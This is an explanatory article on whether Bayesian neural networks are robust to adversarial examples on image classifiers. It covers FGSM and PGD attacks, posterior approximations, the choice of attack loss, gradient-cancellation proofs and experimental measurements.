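# Whether Bayesian neural networks are robust to adversarial examples

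## What Bayesian neural networks and adversarial examples are

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Ordinary training assigns each weight in the network a single value. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights. It predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings, and those that better fit the training data and a prior assumption about the weights count for more. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel it.

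Ordinary networks are very vulnerable to adversarial examples. Several research groups have argued that BNNs are much less vulnerable, even without training aimed at robustness. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) makes a strong version of this claim, that in a suitable limit BNNs are "provably immune to gradient-based adversarial attacks". In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues attacked BNNs of the kind people train in practice and found no meaningful inherent robustness. Much of the disagreement depends on definitions, in particular on what exactly the attacker maximises.

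### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Let $x$ be a clean input, $y$ its correct label and $L(x, y)$ the loss, which is nearly always the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to $y$. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input and tries to solve

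$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y).$$

If the classifier mislabels $x + \delta$, then $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example. The meaning of the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ depends on which norm measures the change. The most common is the max norm ($\ell_\infty$), which limits the change to each pixel separately. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Feng and colleagues use the customary max-norm radii: 0.3 for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (clothing in the same format) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). These radii are customary partly because standard networks fail completely at them. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

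At first it was unclear why such small changes do so much damage. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear function. If a weighted sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the sum increases by almost 8.

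A deep network is not linear, but over short distances it is often close enough, with the gradient of the loss in the role of the weights. That gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, and one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That confidence matters as much here as the error rate, because part of the case for BNNs is that they would assign lower confidence to such errors.

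FGSM is a weak attack by design. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its inventors built it for speed and did not try to find the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ projects the result back into the allowed region. For the max norm, this means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would find points with much higher loss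 than PGD does.

That conjecture assumes informative gradients. If the gradients are zero or mostly noise, PGD fails to find adversarial examples even though they exist nearby, a problem known as gradient masking. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence of robustness, though a successful one proves that the network is vulnerable. Zimmermann (2019) points out in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* that high robust accuracy can come from either the network or the shortcomings of the attack.

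These tests usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture and the full distribution over the BNN's weights, and can draw samples from that distribution just as the defender can. Feng and colleagues draw ten samples at each step of their attacks. The attacker may not know which samples the defender will draw for a given prediction, but this offers little protection, since an average over a hundred networks varies little from one draw to the next. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, also give the attacker full knowledge of the model, prior and posterior in their basic setting, though their attacks need only samples.

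### Prior, posterior and predictive mean

Write $w$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data. A BNN starts from a prior $p(w)$, commonly a Gaussian centred on zero, which expresses what weights are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well a setting of the weights fits the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

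To classify a new input, the BNN averages the class probabilities over the posterior. In practice it averages over $n$ sampled weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_n$:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, w_i).$$

This average is the predictive mean, and the BNN predicts the label with the largest entry in it. A deterministic network is the special case in which a single $w$ has probability 1.

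Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network, because the network may have millions of weights and the posterior has many separate peaks. Every practical BNN is therefore an approximation, and four types recur in the robustness literature.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)** draws samples that approach the exact posterior as the run gets longer. Neal's *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2011) explains it with a frictionless puck sliding over a surface. The puck's position represents the weights, and the surface is low where the posterior density is high. In each round, HMC gives the puck a random momentum, follows its path in small discrete steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point using a test that corrects for the error those steps introduce. Each step needs a gradient over the entire training set. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021),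 Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used 512 of Google's machine-learning chips to run HMC on a 20-layer image classifier, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters.

HMC, often treated as the gold standard, provides the best available evidence about the true posterior but only approximates it. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues compared independent runs with a standard convergence test. About 91% of the predicted probabilities passed, but some individual weights clearly failed. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the same samples and found that accuracy differed between runs by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image, which suggests that each run had explored a different region of the posterior.

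**Mean-field variational inference (VI)** replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family: an independent Gaussian for each weight. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, showed how to fit the Gaussians by ordinary gradient descent and called the method Bayes by Backprop. Training minimises

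$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big],$$

where $q$ is the approximation. The first term penalises distance from the prior and the second rewards fit to the data. The network needs two numbers per weight, a mean and a spread, so its parameter count doubles. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a recent tutorial, teaches the method in essentially this form. The price of the simplicity is that $q$ has a single peak and ignores correlations between weights. Izmailov and colleagues found the predictions of standard VI further from those of HMC than the predictions of a plain ensemble of separately trained networks, which makes no claim to be Bayesian.

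**Monte Carlo dropout** requires the least computation of the four. Dropout switches off random units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proved in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. The approximating distribution consists of weight matrices with randomly chosen columns set to zero. To predict, one leaves dropout on, runs the same input through the network several times and averages the outputs. Any network already trained with dropout can be used as a BNN in this sense without retraining.

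**Function-space variational inference (FSVI)**, as described in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rudner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), compares the approximate posterior with the prior through the distributions they induce over the network's outputs. The outputs are what matter, and a prior that looks sensible for individual weights may tell us very little about them. An exact comparison would involve every possible set of inputs, so FSVI makes two approximations. It replaces the network with a linear function of its weights near their mean, which makes the outputs Gaussian and gives a formula for the KL divergence between the two output distributions. It then evaluates that formula on a few random sets of "context points" and keeps the largest value. The prior can be chosen to favour high uncertainty at inputs far from the training data, which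 is desirable if adversarial examples lie there.

### Disagreement and ambiguity

A BNN can be unsure of a label for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous, so that every plausible network hesitates over it, or the plausible networks may each be sure and yet contradict one another. Entropy separates these. For class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ the entropy is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and for two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 at (0.5, 0.5). The uncertainty of the predictive mean then splits into two parts:

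$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The data part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which weights were right. It is never negative, and it is zero when all the samples agree.

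Suppose two posterior samples give class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each sample has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the data uncertainty, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty. If both samples instead give (0.5, 0.5), the mean and total are the same, but all of the uncertainty is data uncertainty. The two cases can't be distinguished from the predictive mean alone. A deterministic network gives an estimate of data uncertainty only.

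BNNs looked promising as detectors because they can represent uncertainty about the model itself. Gal and Ghahramani point out that an ordinary network can output a high probability even when the model is uncertain. A single fitted function, extrapolated far from the training data, can return an unjustified probability of 1. Other functions that fit the data equally well may give different outputs there, and epistemic uncertainty reflects those differences.

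But it need not. If two samples both give the wrong class a probability of 0.99, the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero, so no sensible threshold on either quantity would flag the input. The decomposition does not rule out an attack that produces this result, and whether an attacker can achieve it against a BNN is an empirical question.

### The two gradients an attacker can use

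Against a deterministic network there is one loss and one gradient. Against a BNN there are two reasonable candidates, and they can disagree completely. Let $p_i$ be the probability that sample $i$ gives to the true class. The attacker can average the probabilities first and then take the loss, or take the loss of each sample and average those:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Big), \qquad \bar{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i.$$

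The first expression is the loss of the average and the second is the average loss. Their gradients with respect to the input are

$$\nabla L_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{\sum_i \nabla p_i}{\sum_i p_i}, \qquad \nabla \bar{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}.$$

For example, two samples might give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02, and these might change at rates of −0.1 and +0.05 along some direction in input space. The mean probability is 0.46 and changes at −0.025, so the loss of the average prediction has derivative 0.025/0.46, or about +0.05. The average of the two losses has derivative (0.111 − 2.5)/2, or about −1.19, which has the opposite sign and is more than twenty times as large. An attacker must therefore move forward along this direction to raise the loss of the average prediction, but backward to raise the average loss. Moving backward increases the mean probability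 of the true class, so an attack on the average loss makes the BNN more confident in the right answer. The max-norm forms of FGSM and PGD keep only the sign of each gradient component, so if the direction is a single pixel, the attacker moves that pixel the full step the wrong way.

Both gradients are weighted averages of the per-sample loss gradients, and they differ only in the weights. The average loss weights every sample equally, while the loss of the average gives sample $i$ weight $p_i / \sum_j p_j$, which here is 98% for the first sample and 2% for the second. The second sample is already wrong, and its probability for the true class is so low that reducing it further barely changes the average. But the average loss multiplies the derivative of that probability by 1/0.02 = 50, so the second sample dominates the gradient.

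Because the negative logarithm is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average prediction. In the example, the two are 2.01 and 0.78. An attacker can therefore raise the average loss while barely changing the prediction. Pushing the second sample from 0.02 down to 0.0002 adds 2.3 to the average loss but lowers the predictive mean for the true class only from 0.46 to 0.45. With three classes, the true class may well still have the highest predicted probability. For this reason, Feng and colleagues consider maximizing the average loss the weaker attack for convex losses such as cross-entropy, and recommend maximizing the loss of the average prediction.

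The average loss is, however, the right target for a different predictor. *Adv-BNN* (2018), which proposes an adversarially trained BNN, defines the network's answer as the label with the smallest expected loss, and its attack maximises that same expected loss for the true label. With cross-entropy, this rule compares geometric means of the probabilities, whereas the predictive mean compares arithmetic means. If the two samples above are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.02, 0.49, 0.49), the predictive mean favours the true first class, but the average loss is 2.01 for that class and 1.85 for each of the others, so the expected-loss rule is wrong even without an attack. An attack has to match the rule the network uses to predict, which for a BNN in the usual sense is the predictive mean.

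The gradient of the average loss is also easier to estimate. The average loss is a plain expectation, so the gradient from one random sample is an unbiased estimate of its gradient, and the attack in *Adv-BNN* draws one new sample at each step. The gradient of the loss of the average prediction is a ratio of two expectations. Arce and colleagues derive the same ratio for attacks on the whole predictive distribution and note that plugging sample averages into it gives a biased estimate. They remove the bias with a more elaborate sampling scheme. Zimmermann objected to the single-sample attack for a different reason, that one network's gradient can point in an unrepresentative direction, and proposed averaging the gradients of many samples. This reduces the noise, but the attack still targets the average loss, because an average of loss gradients is the gradient of the average loss. Bortolussi,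 Carbone and colleagues (2022) also define their attack using the average loss in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, one of several published evaluations that used this weaker gradient.

### Two claims and the comparison that tests them

The claim that BNNs are robust can mean two different things. The first is that a BNN still predicts the right label after an attack, so the true class still has the largest entry in the predictive mean. Robust accuracy measures this directly. The second is that the BNN's uncertainty is high when an attack makes it predict the wrong label. A system can then use selective prediction, refusing to answer when the uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold and perhaps passing the input to a person.

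Either claim could hold without the other. A BNN whose labels flip easily would still be useful if its uncertainty rose on every flipped input. Conversely, an attacker might leave the label unchanged but raise the uncertainty until the system declines to answer ordinary inputs. PGD on the loss tests the first claim, but a fair test of the second needs an attack that also targets the uncertainty. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) attacks both the labels and the predictive entropy of BNNs trained with VI.

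Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that averaging networks' predictions would prevent misclassification. They noted that networks with different architectures or training data often misclassify the same adversarial example, and that averaging models did not reduce vulnerability much. Averaging corrects few errors if the models make the same ones. But the argument for BNNs relies on a specific property of the posterior, which an ensemble of a few trained networks may not have.

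Both claims require comparing the BNN with a deterministic network of the same architecture, trained on the same data and attacked at the same radius with equal strength. Without this comparison, a high robust accuracy may only reflect a small radius or a weak attack. Equal attack strength is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A program that averages loss gradients attacks a deterministic network at full strength, because the loss of the average prediction is the same as the average loss. For a BNN the two differ, so the same program optimizes the wrong objective. Identical code and settings can therefore produce a gap in robust accuracy between two networks that are equally easy to fool.

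## Why averaging over the posterior could cancel the attack gradient

FGSM and PGD move an input along the gradient of a loss, and for a BNN that gradient is an average over posterior samples. If the samples' gradients point in different directions, their average can be much shorter than any one of them, and if they cancel exactly, it is zero. A gradient attack then has no direction to follow, even though each sampled network would be easy to fool on its own. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* proposed this cancellation as the reason BNNs had looked robust in earlier experiments. The same six researchers later proved the cancellation for a special case in the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues.

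### Slopes off the data manifold

An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, but almost every point in that space looks like static. The theory assumes that natural inputs lie on a data manifold, a smooth set of lower dimension than the full space. An input can move along the manifold, towards other natural inputs, or in an orthogonal direction, perpendicular to it. Real image data fit the low-dimensional assumption at least roughly. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) found that 95% of the variance lies in 153 directions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each.

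If a network has zero loss at every point of the manifold, moving along the manifold doesn't change the loss, so any nonzero gradient must be orthogonal to the manifold. If the manifold filled a ball around the input, there would be no orthogonal directions, and a gradient attack confined to that ball would fail. Such a network can therefore be vulnerable to gradient attacks only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, and even there it may be safe at many points.

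Zero loss on the whole manifold is a strong assumption. *Additional theory background and proofs*, the supplement to the 2020 paper, takes it from work by Rotskoff, Vanden-Eijnden and others on networks with infinitely many hidden units and unlimited training data. Training such a network amounts to moving a distribution over hidden units. The loss is a convex function of that distribution, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and under some technical conditions it reaches zero loss.

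At exactly zero loss, however, the loss gradient vanishes for a deterministic network too, without any averaging. Squared error and cross-entropy are never negative, so a point with zero loss is a minimum in every direction, including the orthogonal ones. The gradient of the squared error is $2(f(x) - y)\nabla f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the network's output, and the first factor is zero when the fit is perfect. The published proofs do not address this problem.

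The argument makes more sense for the gradient of the output, which can be large in orthogonal directions no matter how well the network fits. In practice the loss is always slightly above zero, so the attacker sees the output gradient multiplied by a small number. An attacker can also take a first step in a random direction, which moves the loss away from its minimum. The main theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues is about the output gradient, and so is most of what follows.

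### Mirror-image networks

The training data constrain the network's output only on the manifold. Away from it, a flexible enough network can have any slope. Bortolussi and colleagues make this precise with a result from differential geometry, which says that a smooth function on a manifold can be extended to the surrounding space with freely chosen orthogonal derivatives. Very wide networks can approximate any smooth function together with its derivatives. So for any vector $v$ of orthogonal slopes and any point on the manifold, there are two weight settings that agree everywhere on the manifold but have orthogonal gradients $v$ and $-v$ at that point. The 2020 construction takes a trained network with orthogonal gradient $v$ at the attacked input and adds a small bump that is zero on the manifold and outside a small ball. The bump has a slope of $-2v$ at that input, which changes the gradient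 there to $-v$.

Such steep slopes are not just a theoretical possibility. Melamed and colleagues proved that ordinary training leaves them in place in two-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) when the data lie in a linear subspace, a flat set through the origin. Each gradient step changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by a combination of training inputs, and this combination lies in the subspace too. The orthogonal part of the weights therefore never moves from its random initial value. If $q$ of the $d$ input dimensions are orthogonal to the data and a fraction $a$ of the hidden units is active, the orthogonal gradient of the output has length at least

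$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,q}{2d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-q/16}$. For $d = 784$, $q = 631$ and $a = 1/2$, this gives 0.45. When there are many more orthogonal dimensions than hidden units, Melamed and colleagues also proved that a single orthogonal direction can flip the label of any point in the subspace, with only the length of the step depending on the point.

Two mirror-image networks have the same outputs on the manifold, so they fit the training data equally well. Under an uninformative prior, such as a very wide Gaussian, they therefore have about the same posterior density. The 2020 paper concluded that their opposite gradients cancel in the posterior average, and presented this as a theorem for any smooth manifold in the limit of unlimited data.

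The existence of a partner for every network does not guarantee that the gradients cancel. Suppose networks with slope +1 occupy twice as much of the weight space as networks with slope −1. Every network can still have a mirror image of equal density, but the average slope is 1/3. The construction also picks a different partner for each attacked input, so it doesn't give a fixed pairing of the networks. A reviewer of *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* objected that the proof seemed incomplete because it never showed that the orthogonal gradient has mean zero. Bortolussi and colleagues in effect agree, describing the 2020 result as a proof that the mirror-image network exists, plus a conjecture that the gradients cancel. They add that opposite gradients must have equal weight under the posterior.

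Another reviewer suggested a simpler argument. With enough data, the posterior of a well-behaved model concentrates around the true weights, so the average loss approaches the loss of a single network that fits perfectly. That loss is at its minimum, so its gradient vanishes. This happens without any cancellation between samples, because the samples are nearly identical, and a deterministic network with the same weights would be just as safe. The argument also requires data that determine all the weights. When the data lie on a lower-dimensional set, exactly the weights that produce the orthogonal gradient stay undetermined, however much data there is.

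### The proof for infinitely wide networks

Bortolussi and colleagues closed the gap by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, whose posterior mean has a formula. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. Under the prior, the output of a very wide BNN is a sum of many small, independent contributions, so it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. As the width grows, the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process, and the posterior converges as well.

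Let the data manifold be a linear subspace. For a regression problem with training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, targets $y$ and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad a = (K_N + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

where $K_N$ is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The coefficients $a_i$ do not depend on $x$, so only the kernel matters for the slope. Now take a unit vector $v$ orthogonal to the subspace. Its inner product with every point of the subspace is zero. If the kernel is a function $g$ of the inner product, or of the squared distance, its derivative in the direction $v$ at a point $x$ in the subspace is

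$$g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2g'(\|x - x_i\|^2)\; v \cdot (x - x_i) = 0.$$

The second expression is zero because the difference between two points in a subspace also lies in that subspace. Wide fully connected networks have slightly more general kernels, which depend on $x \cdot x$, $x \cdot x_i$ and $x_i \cdot x_i$. The chain rule then gives one term with the factor $v \cdot x$ and one with the factor $v \cdot x_i$, and both are zero. Each term in the sum is zero regardless of the labels, the noise or the number of training points.

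In classification, the network outputs a score that another function converts into a class probability, and the posterior over scores is no longer Gaussian. The posterior mean is still a weighted sum of kernel values with weights that do not depend on $x$, so the same calculation applies. To extend both results to BNNs, Bortolussi and colleagues use the convergence of the posterior and assume the boundedness needed to take the limit of the gradient.

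The proved result requires a linear subspace, whereas the 2020 claim allowed any smooth manifold. For curved manifolds, Bortolussi and colleagues expect only approximate cancellation, because many kernels give weight mainly to nearby training points, where a curved surface is almost flat. However, the proof works for a training set of any size and does not require zero loss.

The same calculation determines the whole distribution of the slope. The slope of the random function at $x$ in the direction $v$ has covariance $\partial_v K(x, x_i)$ with the function's value at $x_i$. This covariance is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The labels therefore give no information about the slope, so its posterior is the same as its prior, with mean zero and the original variance. This holds for classification too, because the labels depend on the function only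 through its values at the training inputs. It also explains a remark by Bortolussi and colleagues that the orthogonal gradient vanishes only in expectation, since the individual functions and networks keep their slopes.

For one common kernel the effect of a large orthogonal step has an exact formula as well. The squared-exponential kernel is $K(x, x') = s^2 \exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ is the length scale over which the function varies and $s^2$ is its prior variance. An orthogonal step of length $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$ to the squared distance from every training input, so

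$$m(x + \delta v) = e^{-\delta^2/2\ell^2}\, m(x).$$

An orthogonal step of one length scale reduces the posterior mean to 61% of its value, and a step of three length scales reduces it to about 1%. The sign never changes, so a binary classifier that uses the sign of the mean keeps its label under an orthogonal perturbation of any size, although the score gets very close to zero. This behavior is specific to the squared-exponential kernel. For other kernels, the theorem only determines the slope at the subspace.

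### A shorter argument from symmetry

The following argument, which is in neither paper, reaches the same conclusion without Gaussian processes or infinite width. Let $R$ be the reflection through the data subspace, which leaves the part of an input along the subspace unchanged and reverses the orthogonal part. Suppose the network's first layer is fully connected, so each of its hidden units computes $w \cdot x + b$. Since $w \cdot (Rx) = (Rw) \cdot x$, reflecting the input has the same effect as reflecting the first-layer weights.

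If the prior on these weights is invariant under rotations and reflections, as a Gaussian with equal variances is, reflecting the weights does not change their prior density. It does not change the likelihood either, because every training input lies in the subspace and the reflection leaves it unchanged. The posterior is therefore symmetric under $R$, so the BNN makes the same prediction at $x + \delta v$ and $x - \delta v$. A differentiable function with this symmetry has zero slope at $\delta = 0$.

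This argument fills the gap in the 2020 proof. Reflection pairs every network with one partner that works for all inputs, and it preserves volume in weight space, so opposite gradients count equally in the average. Like the average score, the averaged class probabilities are symmetric. So are both of the attacker's possible objectives, the loss of the average prediction and the average loss, and the orthogonal gradient is therefore zero for either one. The argument requires a subspace that contains all the training inputs, and either the exact posterior or an approximation that preserves its symmetry.

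### A model with two weights

The smallest example is the linear model $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with independent $N(0, 1)$ priors on the weights. The probability of the positive class is $1/(1 + e^{-f})$. Suppose that $x_2 = 0$ in every training input. The data manifold is then the $x_1$ axis, and $x_2$ is the orthogonal direction.

The second weight is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the likelihood, and its posterior is still $N(0, 1)$ after any amount of training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that this holds more generally for neural networks. If an input feature is zero in all the training data, and a weight attached to it is independent of the other weights under the prior, that weight's posterior equals its prior. In MNIST this happens with pixels near the edge of the image that are black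 in every training example.

The gradient of the score with respect to $x_2$ is $w_2$. Its posterior mean is zero, but a typical sample has a slope of about 0.8, positive or negative. Suppose the data have fixed $w_1$ close to 3, and take a positive example with $x_1 = 1$. At $x_2 = 0$, every sampled network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. Moving to $x_2 = 2$ fools a network with $w_2 = -2$, because its score falls to $3 - 4 = -1$ and its probability for the correct class to 0.27. The probability averaged over the posterior is still 0.87 at that point, and about 0.81 at $x_2 = 3$.

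About a third of the sampled networks (those with $|w_2| > 1$) have an adversarial example with $|x_2| \le 3$, but the posterior average has none at any distance. For every network whose score moves towards the wrong answer, there is another whose score moves equally far towards the right one. Both scores start at 3, so the pair's average probability for the correct class stays above one half.

If an attacker or defender draws only $n$ samples, the slopes cancel imperfectly. The average of $n$ independent values of $w_2$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.32 for ten samples and 0.1 for a hundred. The remaining slope depends on which networks were sampled.

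### Removing the slope without averaging

Weight decay, a standard part of training, is a simpler remedy in this model. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The data do not constrain $w_2$, so the penalty shrinks it to zero. The resulting single network has $w_1$ near 3 and ignores $x_2$. Its probability for the correct class is 0.95 whatever the value of $x_2$, while the BNN's probability drifts towards one half as $x_2$ grows.

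Izmailov and colleagues point out that when a model is linear in its weights, averaging the outputs of the posterior samples gives the same result as using the single most probable weight setting. In the two-weight model, for example, the score is 3 either way, and a difference appears only after the nonlinear step that turns scores into probabilities. In a real network, hidden units introduce a nonlinearity much earlier, so random weights on unused directions can do more harm.

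On MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC samples from a fully connected BNN with a single network trained to maximise the posterior density, which with a Gaussian prior amounts to weight decay. They projected the first-layer weights onto the principal components of the images. Along components with almost no variance, the HMC weights were distributed almost exactly like the prior, while the single network's weights were close to zero. Random noise along the 50 components with the least variance lowered the BNN's accuracy but had little effect on the single network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 components with the most variance. The experiment used random noise rather than an attack, but it shows that a zero average slope does not make the BNN insensitive to orthogonal changes.

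Melamed and colleagues calculated how fast weight decay shrinks the orthogonal weights in their two-layer networks. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, each step multiplies these weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so after $T$ steps the bound on the orthogonal gradient has been multiplied by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$. For $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, this factor is 0.007 after 100,000 steps. Starting from smaller weights has the same effect. In one experiment, they reduced the initial first-layer weights of a three-layer network and then attacked it with PGD, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. The smaller the initial weights, the larger the perturbation needed to change a label, for both orthogonal and unrestricted attacks. Attacks confined to the data subspace were about as effective as before.

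The 2020 paper acknowledges that the posterior is probably not the only ensemble whose gradients cancel. It argues, however, that the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, would fail because it varies the networks only along the manifold. That is true if all the networks start from the same weights. But if each starts from its own random weights and trains without weight decay, the orthogonal weights keep their initial values, which are distributed symmetrically around zero. The reflection argument then applies to the ensemble as it does to the posterior, so the expected orthogonal gradient is zero.

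This makes one result in *Additional theory background and proofs* hard to reconcile with the theory. An ensemble of 100 ordinarily trained networks was no more robust on MNIST than a single network, while a BNN trained with VI appeared far more robust. If cancellation in directions orthogonal to a linear subspace explained the BNN's advantage, the ensemble should have been more robust too. Either the attacks on the ensemble used other directions, which the theorem does not cover, or something else explains the BNN's advantage.

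### Gradients measured in trained networks

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the theorem on a regression problem for which they knew the manifold exactly. The inputs have two coordinates and lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the target function is $0.2x_1^2 - x_1$. They trained networks with one hidden layer, some with HMC and some with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and measured the slope of the output perpendicular to the line at 70 points. For HMC, they averaged the slope over posterior samples and varied the noise level, which is the assumed standard deviation of the observations. All the networks fitted the data well, with an expected loss below 0.02.

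| Training method | 16 hidden units | 64 hidden units | 512 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, noise level 0.4 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| HMC, noise level 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| HMC, noise level 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| SGD | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.123 |

*Average orthogonal gradient on the line, from Bortolussi and colleagues.*

With 512 hidden units, the average orthogonal gradient was 0.013 for HMC at noise level 0.4 and 0.123 for SGD, a ratio of about nine. At noise level 0.1, the ratio was below three. The slopes along the line were much larger, around 1.2 to 1.3 for HMC and 1.5 for SGD, and hardly changed with width. The data determine the slope in that direction, so averaging should not cancel it.

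Bortolussi and colleagues interpret the decline with width as convergence towards the infinite-width limit, which they say is much slower for SGD. This isn't clear from the numbers. Between 16 and 512 units, the SGD gradient fell by a factor of 3.5, which is within the range of 2.4 to 4.2 for the HMC gradients. Their interpretation also has a more basic problem. Reflection through the line $x_1 = x_2$ swaps the two inputs, so if the prior treats both inputs alike, the exact posterior mean is zero by symmetry at every width, even with 16 units. The non-zero HMC entries must then be sampling error, because there were too few samples or because networks and their mirror images were not sampled equally often. A lower noise level makes the posterior narrower and probably harder to explore, which would explain why the gradients were larger at lower noise.

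The comparison is also uneven because it matches an average over many networks with a single SGD network. Averaging many SGD networks with different initial weights would have shown how much of the ratio of nine is due to the posterior and how much to averaging alone. A single network trained with enough weight decay would have been another useful comparison.

The 2020 paper reports an earlier test on the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents in the plane. The test used HMC on networks with 32 to 512 hidden units and 5,000 to 15,000 training points, and kept only models with more than 80% accuracy. The average loss gradient at 100 test points shrank as the networks and training sets grew. The later theorem does not cover this case because the crescents are curved. A better fit would also reduce the loss gradient without any cancellation, as it does for a single network.

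Nobody knows the manifold for images, so both papers measured the whole gradient and watched how it changed as they averaged over more posterior samples. The HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, about 1.8 million parameters, and was roughly 95% accurate on MNIST and 89% on FashionMNIST. A second BNN, trained with VI, reached 95% and 92%. The 2020 experiment used 1,000 test images from each dataset. The gradient of a single sampled network was far from zero, but the components of the averaged gradient settled around zero by about 100 samples. Bortolussi and colleagues repeated the measurement on 250 images per dataset and found that the gradient shrank faster and to a smaller value for HMC than for VI. They attribute the difference to VI's cruder approximation of the posterior.

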